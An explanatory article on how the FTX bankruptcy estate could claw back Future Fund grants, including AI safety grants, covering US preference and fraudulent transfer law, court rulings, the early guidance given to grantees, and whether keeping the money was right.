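# Bankruptcy clawbacks of FTX Future Fund grants

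## What is a clawback, and which FTX grants were within reach?

A clawback is the recovery of money that a company paid out before it went bankrupt. US law allows the bankrupt company's representatives to ask a court to undo certain past payments and order the recipients to return the money, which then goes to the company's creditors. The usual targets are lenders, suppliers and company insiders. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the same rules applied to charities and individuals who had accepted grants from its philanthropic arm, including people working on AI safety.

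### The failure of FTX and the Chapter 11 filing

FTX ran exchanges on which customers traded and stored cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. He and a few other executives let Alameda freely use customers' deposits. According to FTX's bankruptcy estate, the deposits went to private homes and jets, investments, and political and charitable contributions. Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware summarised the estate's account in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, issued in February 2026 in a suit against one grantee. In *FTX Failure*, the accounting professor Peter Easton compared bank records with customer balances and found that in June 2022 FTX owed its customers $11.3 billion in ordinary currency while the bank accounts held $2.3 billion.

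The gap caused FTX to collapse in November, when customers rushed to withdraw their money. Blockworks, in *FTX Lost up to $2B in User Funds, $10B Sent to Alameda*, put the run at $6 billion. Binance, a rival exchange, offered to rescue FTX but then backed out, and FTX filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware.

Chapter 11 puts a company under a court's protection while it reorganises or sells itself off. Creditors must stop collecting from it individually and wait for a plan that divides what is left. The FTX filing listed 134 companies, each called a "debtor". The debtors' property and legal claims make up the "estate", which new managers run for the creditors' benefit. By law, the estate's property includes every legal or equitable interest that a debtor held on the filing date, wherever the property is and whoever has it.

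Bankruptcy law allows some past payments to be undone because a company close to failure can use them to change who bears the loss. Suppose a company owes ten customers $100 each and has $500 left. Each customer would get $50 if they shared it equally. If the company pays one favoured customer in full the week before it files for bankruptcy, the other nine share $400 and get about $44 each. If it gives the $100 to a charity instead, all ten share $400 and get $40 each. In *Merit Management Group v. FTI Consulting* (2018), the US Supreme Court described the power to undo such payments as a way to increase the assets available to creditors and ensure equity among them. The official notes to the modern Bankruptcy Code trace its fraudulent transfer rule to an English statute of 1570.

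"Clawback" is the everyday word for two legal steps, undoing a payment, which lawyers call "avoidance", and getting the money back, which falls under a different section of the Code. The Code gives these powers to a trustee, but in a Chapter 11 case the company's own management usually exercises them, as the law firm Dechert notes in *Resolving Circuit Split, US Supreme Court Holds Section 546(e) Safe Harbor Applies* (2018). This happened at FTX, so grantees heard from lawyers for the same group of companies that had paid them, now under new leadership.

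### The Future Fund

The Future Fund was the part of the FTX Foundation that paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects. It launched publicly in late February 2022, less than nine months before the bankruptcy. By its first public update, in June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and about $25 million more was likely to follow soon (Future Fund, 2022). A press estimate at the time of the collapse put the total at $160 million. The FTX group as a whole gave more to charity. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), an independent review ordered by the bankruptcy court, mentions more than 300 non-profits that together received over $200 million from the group.

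Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of the 262 grants and about $20 million of the money. The average AI grant was around $260,000, roughly half the fund's overall average. Across all 262 grants, the 41 of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million. The 119 under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, or around $17,000 each, which might support one person for a few months.

Most of the AI recipients first dealt with a part-time grantmaker rather than the fund's staff. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through "regranting", in which the Future Fund (2022) gave these grantmakers budgets to spend on projects they knew about. By June more than 100 people had such budgets, typically between $100,000 and a few million dollars. They sent their recommendations to the fund, which checked them mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest and usually answered within 72 hours. A researcher could get a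 project funded within days of talking to an acquaintance, and had little reason to ask which company's account the money would come from.

The recipients were a mixed group. Goodly Labs, a non-profit focused on artificial intelligence, received $685,000 in two payments. An individual received $300,000 to write a book about how to work out humans' "utility function", a formal description of what people want. A company that makes animated YouTube videos about rationality and effective altruism received $400,000. Effective altruism is the movement for doing good by evidence and calculation, and the Future Fund drew its staff and many of its grantees from it.

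### How a grant travelled

Much of the money started out as customer deposits. For a time, FTX had customers wire dollars to North Dimension, a subsidiary of the trading firm Alameda. North Dimension claimed on its website to sell laptops and phones, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Customers Sent Money to a Fake Electronics Retailer*. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted by DL News, said that North Dimension "deliberately did not have a name that was readily-identifiable" with Alameda. Customer deposits there and in several other Alameda and FTX accounts mixed with the companies' own money.

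FTX had publicly promised to give the foundation at least 1% of its fee revenue. Cleary recounts that the debtors' investigators found the foundation's grants instead came from a variety of accounts, several of which held a mix of customer and corporate money. Grants from those accounts could reach their recipients in more than one way.

Some of the grant money passed through FTX Philanthropy, Inc., a Delaware non-profit corporation formerly called FTX Foundation, Inc. Bankman-Fried was its sole member, and FTX executives sat on its board. It had its own bank accounts, but the money in them came from other companies in the group. Investigators traced all of the roughly $10 million in the accounts they examined to three sources: North Dimension, the main exchange company, and the operator of FTX's US exchange.

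In the other arrangement, the foundation approved a grant and the money went straight from a debtor's account to the grantee. The investigators traced the May 2022 book grant and the June YouTube grant to a North Dimension account that took in customer deposits. *Will projects which recently received grants via FTX Foundation, Inc*, a question a user posted on the prediction market Manifold around the time of the collapse, reproduces an earlier comment from one of the people running the Future Fund. That person said payment might come from the non-profit, from a board member's donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose owner recommends where the money goes), or from something else if the fund was investing in a business.

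The route a grant took mattered because the estate can only undo a transfer of a debtor's property, and FTX Philanthropy was not a debtor or listed among the companies in the bankruptcy filing. A grantee whose agreement and bank transfer both named FTX Philanthropy could argue that no bankrupt company had paid it. This argument was not available to a grantee paid directly by North Dimension. The estate responds that the non-profit was a conduit for the debtors' money, and in February 2026 the court allowed a claim on that theory to go forward.

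Many grantees did not know which position they were in. They had applied to the "FTX Future Fund", which was the name of a programme, and the name on the bank transfer might be one they had never seen. Even the estate's lawyers have had trouble identifying the source of a grant. Goodly Labs received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 from what the complaint describes as a "Prime Trust – FTX account". The lawyers argued in their briefs that this account belonged to a debtor, but the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware found it unclear whose account it was and noted that the lawyers had alleged in the complaint that the money passed through FTX Philanthropy.

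### How far back the estate could reach

The estate can undo a payment only if it was made within a set period before the bankruptcy filing on 11 November 2022. The length of this "look-back period" depends on the type of claim.

The shortest lookback period applies to preferences, which are payments of an existing debt that leave one creditor better off than the rest. Section 547 of the US Code (2024) allows the estate to go back 90 days from the bankruptcy filing, to 13 August 2022. If the creditor was an insider of the debtor, such as a director or an affiliated company, the period is one year, back to November 2021.

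Fraudulent transfers have a longer look-back period. Despite the name, a fraudulent transfer claim can succeed against a recipient who did nothing wrong. It depends on the debtor's intent, or on whether a debtor in poor financial health got too little in return. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code (Title 11) covers transfers made within two years before the filing, which in this case means since 11 November 2020. In 2005, Congress extended that period from one year to two.

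Section 544 also lets the estate bring state-law claims that one of the debtor's ordinary creditors could have brought outside bankruptcy. Under the Delaware Code's *Fraudulent Transfers* chapter, a creditor generally has four years from the transfer to sue or, in cases of actual fraud, one year from discovery if that ends later. If the creditor could still have sued on the day of the bankruptcy filing, the estate can bring the claim. The four-year period reaches back to 11 November 2018, before FTX opened its exchange.

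| Provision | What it covers | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 547 | Preferences | 90 days before filing | 13 August 2022 |
| Section 548 | Fraudulent transfers under federal law | 2 years before filing | 11 November 2020 |
| Section 544 with Delaware law | Fraudulent transfers under state law | 4 years before filing | 11 November 2018 |
| Section 546(a) | Deadline for the estate to sue on any of these | 2 years after filing | 11 November 2024 |

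The Future Fund existed for less than nine months before the filing, so every grant it paid fell inside the two-year period. Every grant would also have fallen inside the one-year period that Congress replaced. A grantee who wanted to keep the money therefore could not defend against a fraudulent transfer claim by citing the grant's age, and had to argue on other grounds, such as whose money it was or what the debtor had received for it.

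The date made a difference only for a preference claim, which depends on when a grant was paid, and that may be months after it was awarded. Goodly received $500,000 in March, well outside the 90 days before the filing, and the remaining $185,000 on 17 October, 25 days before the filing. When the estate sued Goodly, it treated both payments as fraudulent transfers and did not plead a preference claim for either, so the 90-day limit made no practical difference in that case.

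### The deadline for suing

Besides the look-back periods, which depend on when a grantee received the money, there is a deadline for the estate to sue. Section 546(a) of the US Code generally bars a suit to avoid a transfer once two years have passed since the "order for relief". The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustee's Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* explains that when a company files voluntarily, as FTX did, the filing itself counts as that order. The FTX estate therefore had until 11 November 2024 to sue.

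Those two years could pass without a lawsuit against a grantee. The estate usually began by sending a demand letter, in which its lawyers identified a payment and asked for it back. A demand letter does not by itself compel repayment, because it is not a court order. A grantee who agreed to return some or all of the money would want a release in exchange, which is the estate's signed promise to bring no further claim over that money. Without a release, a grantee could pay back part of a grant and still be sued for the rest.

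If talks were going to run past the deadline, the estate and the grantee could sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the time limit while they negotiate. The grantee avoids an immediate lawsuit but can be sued for longer than the statute would otherwise allow. A grantee who had signed no such agreement, and whom the estate had not sued by 11 November 2024, was generally safe from a new avoidance claim.

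The estate filed the complaint against Goodly on 8 November 2024, three days before the deadline and 32 months after the first of the two payments. The debtors' bankruptcy plan took effect on 3 January 2025, and a new body, the FTX Recovery Trust, took over the lawsuit.

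## On what legal grounds can a charitable grant be undone?

The estate could try to undo a grant under three sections of the Bankruptcy Code: 547 on preferences, 548 on fraudulent transfers, and 544(b), which lets it use state law. Section 547 is a poor fit for a gift, but section 548 fits rather well because a company that gives money away usually gets little in return.

### Preferences need a debt

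To win under section 547, the estate must prove that the debtor paid a creditor for an existing debt while insolvent and within the look-back period, and that the creditor received more than it would have in a liquidation. The US Code presumes that a company was insolvent during the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, which makes insolvency easier to prove for payments in that period.

A pure gift is not a preference under section 547. Nobody has a right to a donation that the donor has not promised, so the recipient is not a creditor and the donor is not paying a debt. If a company wired $50,000 to a charity the day before filing for bankruptcy, section 547 would not cover the gift, though section 548 very likely would.

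Grants paid in instalments are different because the later payments may settle an existing debt. According to Bankruptcy Practice's *Section 6.8 Antecedent Debt* (2007), a company incurs a debt on the day it first becomes legally bound to pay, and the debt came before the payment if the recipient would already have had a claim against the estate. If a company signs an agreement to pay a charity $50,000 a quarter, and the charity could have sued over a missed instalment, each later instalment pays an existing debt. Whether the charity could have sued depends on state contract law. A bare promise to give is usually unenforceable, but it may bind the donor if the charity made commitments in return or hired staff in reliance on it.

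A grantee whose payment meets all the elements of a preference still has defences, which it must prove. The most useful one covers debts that both sides incurred in the ordinary course of their business or financial affairs, if the debtor also paid in the ordinary way. According to the Senate's notes to section 547, the purpose is to leave normal financial relations undisturbed while discouraging unusual payments during a slide into bankruptcy. An instalment that arrived on its scheduled date fits this defence better than one the fund rushed out early. The section also exempts sums below a threshold, which was $7,575 when FTX filed, and requires the estate to consider any defences it could reasonably know about before it sues.

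### Fraudulent transfers

Section 548 covers two kinds of claim. For actual fraud, under section 548(a)(1)(A), the estate must show that the debtor paid with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors. It does not have to prove anything about the recipient's state of mind. The bankruptcy lawyer Friedland notes that the estate must prove intent by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than applies to the rest of its case.

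Judges usually infer intent from the circumstances, since debtors seldom admit it. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Motions to Dismiss the Complaint*, from July 2026, concerns about $1.76 billion in cryptocurrency that the FTX group paid in 2021 to buy back shares from Binance. The estate alleged that Bankman-Fried used about $1 billion of customer deposits for the purchase, which he intended to make FTX look strong while hiding its insolvency. The court found these allegations sufficient for the actual fraud claim to proceed. It distinguished a 2024 ruling, *Alameda Research v. Giles*, in which the estate had also argued that a deal helped project a false image of profitability. That claim failed because the complaint itself included legitimate reasons for the deal.

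Both sides of a grant dispute could use these cases, though neither involved a gift. The estate can argue that Bankman-Fried took customers' money and gave it away to improve FTX's image. A grantee can argue that the Future Fund paid for AI safety research because its staff wanted the research done.

Under section 548(a)(1)(B), the estate can undo a transfer as constructively fraudulent without proving intent. It has to show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was in poor financial shape, meaning that it was insolvent, had unreasonably little capital left for its business, or expected to run up debts it could not pay. The estate has to prove insolvency, which is presumed in a preference case.

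In the Binance suit, the estate relied on an internal balance sheet from mid-2021 that put Alameda's net assets at roughly minus $2.7 billion. The defendants argued that FTX had a strong market position and could raise capital, but the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware replied that this could be true of a company whose insolvency was hidden. The court was deciding only whether the claim could go forward. If the estate proves those figures, Alameda was insolvent at least seven months before the Future Fund launched. For each grant, the estate would still have to show that the company that paid it was in poor financial shape.

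Section 544(b) also allows claims under state law. Delaware's statute has the same two kinds of claim as federal law, and the court in the Binance case analysed the federal and Delaware claims together. The defendants argued that Delaware law should not apply, but they had not identified any conflict with the other laws they proposed, so the court put off deciding the question. The state claims add little for grants paid in 2022, because the federal look-back period already covers those grants.

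### Good faith protects only what the recipient gave

Section 548(c) protects recipients who acted in good faith, but only to the extent that they "gave value to the debtor". The American Bankruptcy Institute gives the example of a buyer who pays $300,000 in good faith for a house worth $1 million. A court can undo the sale, but the buyer keeps a claim on the house for the $300,000. A grantee who gave the donor nothing in return has no such claim, even if it acted in good faith.

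Doing real work for someone other than the payer does not help a recipient keep the money. In *In re Walldesign, Inc* (Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, 2018), a company's owner used a company cheque to buy $5,928.66 worth of oak barrels for his family's vineyard. The seller delivered the barrels, but the bankruptcy court made it return the money. The panel later noted that the barrels had gone to the vineyard and not to the company that paid. A charity is in much the same position, because it may do everything it promised, but the benefit goes to the public and the donor's creditors get none of it.

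For most grants, it is a weak defense to say that FTX got value in return because giving to charity improved its reputation. The US Code defines value as property or the satisfaction of a debt, and the reputational gain would have to be worth about as much as the grant. A $17,000 stipend for one researcher buys very little publicity. A better reputation may also have hurt creditors as a group if it persuaded more customers to deposit money at an insolvent exchange. The argument also helps the estate's claim of actual fraud, since a grantee who says the grants made FTX look good is close to agreeing that Bankman-Fried spent customers' money for that purpose.

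Two cases from Allen Stanford's fraud, a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money, suggest which payments a court might order returned. In *Janvey v. Golf Channel*, a receiver tried to recover $5.9 million that Stanford's bank had spent on television advertising. A federal appeals court first ruled that the advertising was worth nothing to creditors, then withdrew the ruling and asked the Texas Supreme Court about the state's law. In 2016 the Texas court answered that fully performing an arm's-length contract at a market price can count as value, and the Golf Channel kept the money. In *Janvey v. Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee* (2013), by contrast, the same appeals court upheld an order for five party committees to return about $1.6 million in political donations.

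Most grants look more like the political donations. A grantee who had agreed to produce a study for an FTX company's own use at a normal commercial rate would be in a position closer to the Golf Channel's.

### Why spending the money is no defence

Once a court has undone a payment, section 550 of the US Code lets the estate recover the property itself or, if the court orders it, its value. A grantee who spent a $100,000 grant on salaries can therefore owe as much as one who left it in the bank. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit the estate later sued, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that almost all of its roughly $4 million in FTX grants was gone by the time of the collapse. He agreed with a commenter that this did not settle whether Lightcone had to pay. What a grantee has left does affect how much the estate can realistically collect, and so what it might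 accept in a settlement.

The estate can also pursue later recipients of the money. Section 550(b) protects them if they took it for value, in good faith and without knowing that a court could undo the original payment. The first recipient, or "initial transferee", cannot use this defence. The value need not go to the debtor, so employees, contractors and landlords give value when they provide work or premises to the charity. A subgrantee who received a gift from the charity has probably given no value and is more exposed. The estate can collect only once for the same payment, however many recipients it pursues.

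Under these rules, the route a grant took matters even when the money clearly came from a debtor. If FTX Philanthropy was the initial transferee, its grantees were later recipients and could try the section 550(b) defence. If it was only a conduit, a grantee could be the initial transferee and lose that defence. A regranter who only recommended a grant should be safer, because section 550 allows recovery from recipients and those for whose benefit the debtor paid. In the Binance suit, the court dismissed the claims against two executives who had held shares in name only, partly because the complaint did not show that they received any money or benefit.

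### Can a grantee who repays claim the money back?

A recipient who returns a payment may become a creditor of the estate. Under the US Code's *§ 502. Allowance of claims or interests*, a claim that arises from repayment ranks as if it had existed before the bankruptcy, but the court must disallow any claim by a recipient who still owes the estate money. The Ninth Circuit's *In the Matter of Laizure* (2008) describes section 502(h) as generally allowing such claims. FTX's plan projected full payment for general unsecured creditors, so a grantee with a valid claim might get most of its money back.

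Section 502(h) may not help a charity that returns a donation, though. The Eighth Circuit has said that the section assumes a claim already exists and "does not create claims". In the barrel case, the seller repaid the $5,928.66 and then asked to share in the estate as a creditor. The Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel refused because the seller had given the company nothing, so returning the money did not revive any debt. The panel quoted an earlier ruling that limits the claim to what the recipient originally gave in exchange for the payment. On that reasoning, a charity that returns a pure gift would have no claim against the estate. The decision is unpublished and does not bind the Delaware court, but the authorities it quotes support the same conclusion.

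Preferences are more favourable to the grantee. If a grantee returns an instalment that the debtor really owed, the debt is revived and the grantee can claim for it alongside other creditors.

### The charitable safe harbour

The US Congress' *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* shields some gifts of cash or financial instruments to qualifying charities and religious bodies from constructive fraud claims. The donor must be a "natural person", not a company. The gift must also be no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for that year, or else be consistent with the donor's past giving. The Act also stops the estate from using state law to get around the protection.

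None of this protects a grantee paid by an FTX company. A researcher who received a grant personally would also fall outside the Act because an individual is not a qualifying charity. The Act also doesn't block actual fraud claims under section 548, so even a gift from a person could be clawed back if the donor meant to cheat creditors.

Habryka argued that extending the Act to corporations or foundations would have been a substantial improvement. He also said that several judges who ruled against non-profits felt the result was unfair and called for the law to change. The charities' case is understandable, because a small non-profit cannot audit its donors and spends grants on the work the donor wanted. If an individual and a company each give it $20,000, it has no obvious way to know that only the individual's gift could qualify for protection.

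The commenter who debated him sided with the creditors, arguing that a charity at least got some use out of the money, while the victims got nothing from the transfer. They were also more forgiving of insolvent individuals who donate than of insolvent companies, which owe stricter duties to their creditors.

It is also hard to set a limit for companies. A grocery chain has huge sales and thin profits, so 15% of its revenue could be several times its profit. The commenter said a limit based on profit would have given FTX's grantees no protection, because FTX reported large tax losses. A shorter look-back period for charities, which the commenter recalled one state adopting after an earlier fraud, would not have helped much either. Lightcone received all its FTX money within about seven months, and a period short enough to protect it would encourage failing companies to give away money they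 owed to creditors. The commenter suggested that protection for large gifts might depend on a proper audit of the donor.

That last idea seems the most promising to me as a compromise, but it would still leave the problem of actual fraud.

### Recipients outside the US

Courts presume that US laws apply only within the US unless Congress clearly says otherwise, but they disagree about whether the bankruptcy avoidance rules are an exception. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware did not decide the question in the Binance case, because it found that the estate had plausibly alleged a transfer within the US. It looked at where the debtor acted and treated the recipient's location as irrelevant. A grantee in London who received money from a US company's US account therefore cannot rely on their location to avoid a clawback.

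The court also needs personal jurisdiction, which requires the recipient to have enough contact with the US as a whole. The court dismissed the claims against the two Binance executives on this ground too, because they were not US citizens, had never lived or owned property in the US, and had no decision-making power over the shares. The claims against Binance went ahead because it had negotiated with US lawyers, sold shares in a US company and chosen a form of payment that depended on a New York trust. A foreign grantee who only applied online would have a better argument against jurisdiction than one who worked on the grant in Berkeley.

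Even if the estate won in the US, it might need a foreign court to enforce the judgment against a grantee abroad. It could also try to sue under foreign law, where the deadline may be later than the US limit of two years. In England, a foreign bankruptcy representative can ask for recognition and then challenge a transaction at an undervalue, generally within six years if the claim is for money. A British grantee therefore could not be sure that all risk had ended in November 2024, when the US deadline passed.

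### A worked example

Suppose an insolvent FTX debtor signs a $300,000 grant agreement with a US charity on 1 June 2022. It pays $200,000 that day and $100,000 on 1 October. The charity knows nothing of the fraud and is not an insider.

| Provision | $200,000 on 1 June | $100,000 on 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Section 547, preference | No: 163 days before filing, with no earlier debt | Possible if the agreement was binding: 41 days before filing |
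| Section 548(a)(1)(A), actual fraud | Depends on the debtor's intent | Depends on the debtor's intent |
| Section 548(a)(1)(B), constructive fraud | Strong claim | Strong claim if the estate can also undo the promise |
| Section 544(b), Delaware law | Much the same as section 548 | Much the same as section 548 |
| Section 548(c), value and good faith | Little or no protection | Some protection if the debt stands |
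| 1998 safe harbour | No: the donor is a company | No: the donor is a company |
| Section 502(h), claim after repayment | Probably none | Up to $100,000 if repaid as a preference |

The October payment is the harder case. If the June agreement was binding, the charity can argue that the $100,000 paid off a debt, which is value under the US Code. But section 548 also lets the estate undo an obligation, so the estate can argue that the debtor got nothing in return for its June promise, and that without the promise there was no debt to pay off in October. If the charity wins that argument, it still faces a preference claim, because the good-faith protection in section 548(c) does not cover a payment that the estate can undo under section 547. The charity would need the ordinary-course defence.

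If the charity has to repay the $100,000 as a preference, it can then claim that amount as a creditor. It would get back $40,000 if creditors received 40 cents on the dollar, and the full $100,000 if they were paid in full. If it also has to repay the $200,000 as a fraudulent transfer, it probably gets none of that back.

If the charity had spent $180,000 on salaries and passed $50,000 to another researcher as a subgrant, it could still owe the full $300,000. The estate couldn't recover the salaries from the staff, because they worked for their pay, but it could try to recover up to $50,000 from the researcher. Anything it collected from the researcher would reduce what it could take from the charity.

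## What were grantees told to do with the money?

In the first days after the filing, much of the public legal guidance came from Molly Kovite, managing counsel at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that supported AI safety and other causes the Future Fund had backed. Open Philanthropy was her only client, and she told grantees on the Effective Altruism Forum that she could not advise them. She wrote anyway because many people were asking questions and some did not know whether they could pay their rent.

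### The first guidance

Kovite said that grantees who had received money from one of the bankrupt companies after about 11 August 2022 would probably be asked to return some or all of it as a preference. (A commenter corrected the date to 13 August, 90 days before the filing.) To recover older grants, the estate would need a fraudulent transfer claim. She said these claims were less common, harder to prove and more likely to target large or irregular payments, but warned that an innocent recipient could still face one. She also told people with unpaid grant agreements that they might be creditors, but that it was unclear whether such creditors would get anything.

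This was a fair account of a typical corporate bankruptcy, but it didn't apply well to gifts, which usually pay no debt and bring the donor little in return. A grantee who had received money in March could have read it and felt fairly safe. One such grantee had already written on the forum that they weren't "especially worried", partly because of the 90-day rule. A lawyer replied that the estate could also bring a fraudulent transfer claim that required no intent to defraud. Grantees could therefore have seen the larger risk that same week, although nobody outside FTX could yet say when the company had become insolvent.

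The commenters mostly argued about preference claims. One had spoken to lawyers who thought these "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees, which the commenter took to mean under 10%. The lawyer who had raised the fraudulent transfer risk doubted that anyone could give such a low number without showing their reasoning. He listed defences that might support it, including the ordinary-course defence and the possibility that FTX was solvent when it paid. He also noted that Kovite had predicted only that the estate would ask for the money, which is easy to do.

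Kovite then confirmed that she had meant a demand letter. She added that even recipients of small grants might get one, since letters cost almost nothing to send. She told grantees to check which company had paid them, because FTX Foundation, Inc. was not in the bankruptcy and her warning about recent payments did not yet apply to its grantees. Any lawsuit was probably years away.

James Cox, a law professor at Duke University, told the Financial Times that there was probably no legal basis for clawbacks, because the law protects people who accept money without knowing that it is tainted. Forum users warned grantees not to rely on the article, which was mainly about political donations. They were right, because good faith protects a recipient only up to the value the recipient gave the debtor in return.

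### What the outside lawyers added

Open Philanthropy's outside counsel helped write a short explainer on clawbacks, which Kovite shared with her post. The lawyers emphasized more than she had that a claim could succeed against a grantee who had no idea the donor was doing anything wrong. They said claims could also reach subgrantees and subcontractors. They were "still reviewing" how fraudulent transfer law applies to charitable gifts, the question that mattered most to grantees.

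According to the explainer, the estate did not have to send a demand letter before suing. If the estate sued and a grantee did not respond, the grantee would probably lose by default, even with a good defence. A judge could choose to add interest, usually from the date of the bankruptcy filing or the lawsuit, and only rarely from the date of the grant.

Grantees abroad could appear in the US court and argue that it had no jurisdiction over them, or ignore the case and fight any judgment if the estate tried to enforce it in their own country. The lawyers thought pursuing someone overseas would be worthwhile only for larger sums, but did not say how large.

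About two weeks after the collapse, Kovite wrote a second post on whether to delete old messages. In the US, a duty to preserve records generally begins when a person reasonably expects litigation. She suggested a simpler test, which was to keep anything whose deletion might look like a cover-up. Keeping agreements and bank records could also help grantees prove a defence or a claim as a creditor.

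### Hold, spend or return

Kovite disclosed her own family's decision but did not tell grantees whether to spend what they had left. Her husband had a Future Fund grant from before the 90-day period, and the couple had stopped committing any more of it for the time being. She noted that this was easy for them because it barely affected their finances. CoinDesk (2023) reported her disclosure as a suggestion that grantees avoid spending their remaining money.

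Other forum users did advise holding the money. An FAQ on the forum told grantees that they probably shouldn't return it for the moment, and probably shouldn't spend it for at least a few days. Holding the money kept it available for repayment, though it did not reduce what a grantee might owe. Someone with $40,000 left from a $100,000 grant could offer that sum in a settlement, whereas someone who had spent it would have to find the money elsewhere. This was hardest for individuals with few savings, who might also owe income tax on a grant they were afraid to spend.

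An organisation with staff and a lease could not just stop spending. One commenter argued that it should cut what it could and keep paying unavoidable expenses, because closing down or defaulting on its own obligations would probably do more harm than spending the money for a few more months. That seems sound, since the employees and landlord had done nothing wrong either, and not paying them would have given the charity a second set of creditors. Another commenter warned that an organisation expecting to repay a grant should check whether it was still solvent.

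Returning the money immediately was the riskiest choice, even though it looked the most honorable. The bankruptcy court might not excuse a grantee who had already sent the money elsewhere for good reasons. If a grantee received $50,000 and gave all of it to a fund for FTX's customers, the estate could still demand $50,000, and the grantee would have paid $100,000 in total.

In *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, a self-described outsider to effective altruism suggested that grantees set unspent money aside and write to FTX's new chief executive to say so. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in capitals, that nobody should follow legal advice like this from a non-lawyer. Another commenter explained that a grantee who had spent part of the money and paid tax on the rest might need the estate to accept a reduced sum, and that a letter implying the whole grant belonged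 to FTX's creditors would give the estate's lawyers a reason to refuse. The outsider agreed that the suggestion was badly worded and withdrew it.

### The estate's offer to take money back

On 19 December 2022, FTX announced a process for recipients to return payments voluntarily, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Can Crypto Debtors Claw Back Pre-Bankruptcy Transfers?* (2023). The new managers said that a number of recipients had approached them, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Wants to Recover Bankman-Fried's Political Donations*. They said they intended to sue for any payments not returned, and warned that giving the same amount to charity would not stop the estate from recovering the original payment.

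Kovite thought the process might suit grantees who urgently wanted to return the money, but said it was "crucial" to get a release in exchange. She strongly recommended that they see a bankruptcy lawyer first. This advice was probably her most valuable, because it addressed the risk of paying twice.

Under the terms, everyone else had little reason to hurry. The estate said it would seek interest only from the date it sued, so waiting for a letter would not increase the interest it sought. Tax was the main reason not to wait. A commenter pointed out that some individuals might owe US self-employment tax on the grant for 2022 and get no matching relief if they repaid it in a later year.

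The same commenter looked at the aftermath of Bernard Madoff's fraud. The trustee in that case dropped, or decided not to bring, 533 recovery suits because of hardship, and settled a large claim against Hadassah, a non-profit that ran a hospital, for about 58% of the sum at stake. The precedent did not bind the FTX estate, but it suggested that grantees might gain from negotiating.

The estate's first publicised follow-up was a set of letters to politicians, which it announced in February and Schwartz (2023) described in *FTX sends confidential letters to politicians, tells them to pay back $93M*. By September, individual grantees were reporting that they had received requests too.

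Forum users later disagreed about what a grantee gave up by signing a release. In *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*, an anonymous user argued that a charity that repaid a grant could usually claim the money back as a creditor, and that a general release might sign this right away. But the user was not a lawyer and relied heavily on answers from the chatbot Claude. A commenter noted that, according to one of those answers, a court might deny the claim if the charity had given nothing in return for the grant. The appellate rulings on section 502(h) mostly support the commenter, so a charity returning a pure gift probably gave up very little by signing. A charity returning an instalment that FTX had owed it had more to lose, and good reason to ask a lawyer about the wording.

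### Was it right to keep the money?

A grantee could have a good legal defence and still think it wrong to keep money taken from FTX's customers. The day after the filing, Yudkowsky had argued that people who had done the work they were paid for, or still would, had no more duty to repay than the company that sold FTX electricity. FTX had agreed to a $135 million deal to name a sports arena in Miami, and he bet that Miami would not give back all the money it had received. He thought people demanded sacrifices of charity workers because charity workers were likely to take the demand seriously.

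The comparison with the electricity company does not work in law, because FTX got usable electricity for its money. It is stronger as an ethical argument. A researcher who spends six months on a funded project has given up other paid work and cannot get the time back. Another commenter later observed that this is less true of a charity. A charity that receives $500,000 from a fraudster and spends it on cancer research has passed the money on without giving up much of its own.

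Keeping unspent money is harder to defend. The outsider who wanted grantees to assist the clawbacks argued that Bankman-Fried had no right to give the money away, so any agreement about how to use it was illegitimate. On this view, if taking the money was wrong, then returning what remained was right, however useful the project, and would also help the effective altruism movement distance itself from the fraud. CoinDesk similarly asked whether anyone else found it depressing that people were discussing how to set the money aside rather than how to return it.

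Yudkowsky conceded that people who could no longer do the work should perhaps return some of the money, once it was clear that it would reach customers. He also accepted that letting good causes keep the proceeds of fraud might encourage others to commit it on their behalf, but he did not think grantees in hardship should have to pay to prevent that.

Others doubted that repayment would help the victims much. Lawyers' fees would take a share, and investors were already buying customers' claims for 5 to 8 cents on the dollar, so the money might go to a hedge fund. The outsider replied that grantees had no standing to second-guess the legal process, and that customers gained from being able to sell their claims. That second argument is stronger for customers who had not yet sold, since those who had already sold for 5 cents on the dollar got nothing more when the estate recovered more.

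The case for giving up unspent money seems stronger, provided that the grantee could afford it and got a release. Some people acted on that view after the legal risk had passed. One grantee who had received $33,000 and still had about a fifth of it tried for months to return the remainder to the estate. After hearing nothing back, the grantee planned to donate it to Feeding America, a US food charity, because FTX had shown no interest in that cause and so the gift would not advance FTX's aims. Another gave away an entire grant.

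### Replacement funding and help finding a lawyer

Open Philanthropy also invited some grantees to apply for replacement funding. The call, dated 16 November 2022 in the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*, was open to Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community concerned with the long-term future. People who had received their grants but wanted to set them aside for FTX's creditors could apply too. The form was short, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks.

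It did not promise to replace every grant. With less money in the field, it expected to raise its standards and possibly turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants. It also said it did not expect to guarantee grantees against clawbacks. A guarantee might have spared them a lot of worry, but it could have made the estate more willing to sue and less willing to settle, since a wealthy funder would be paying.

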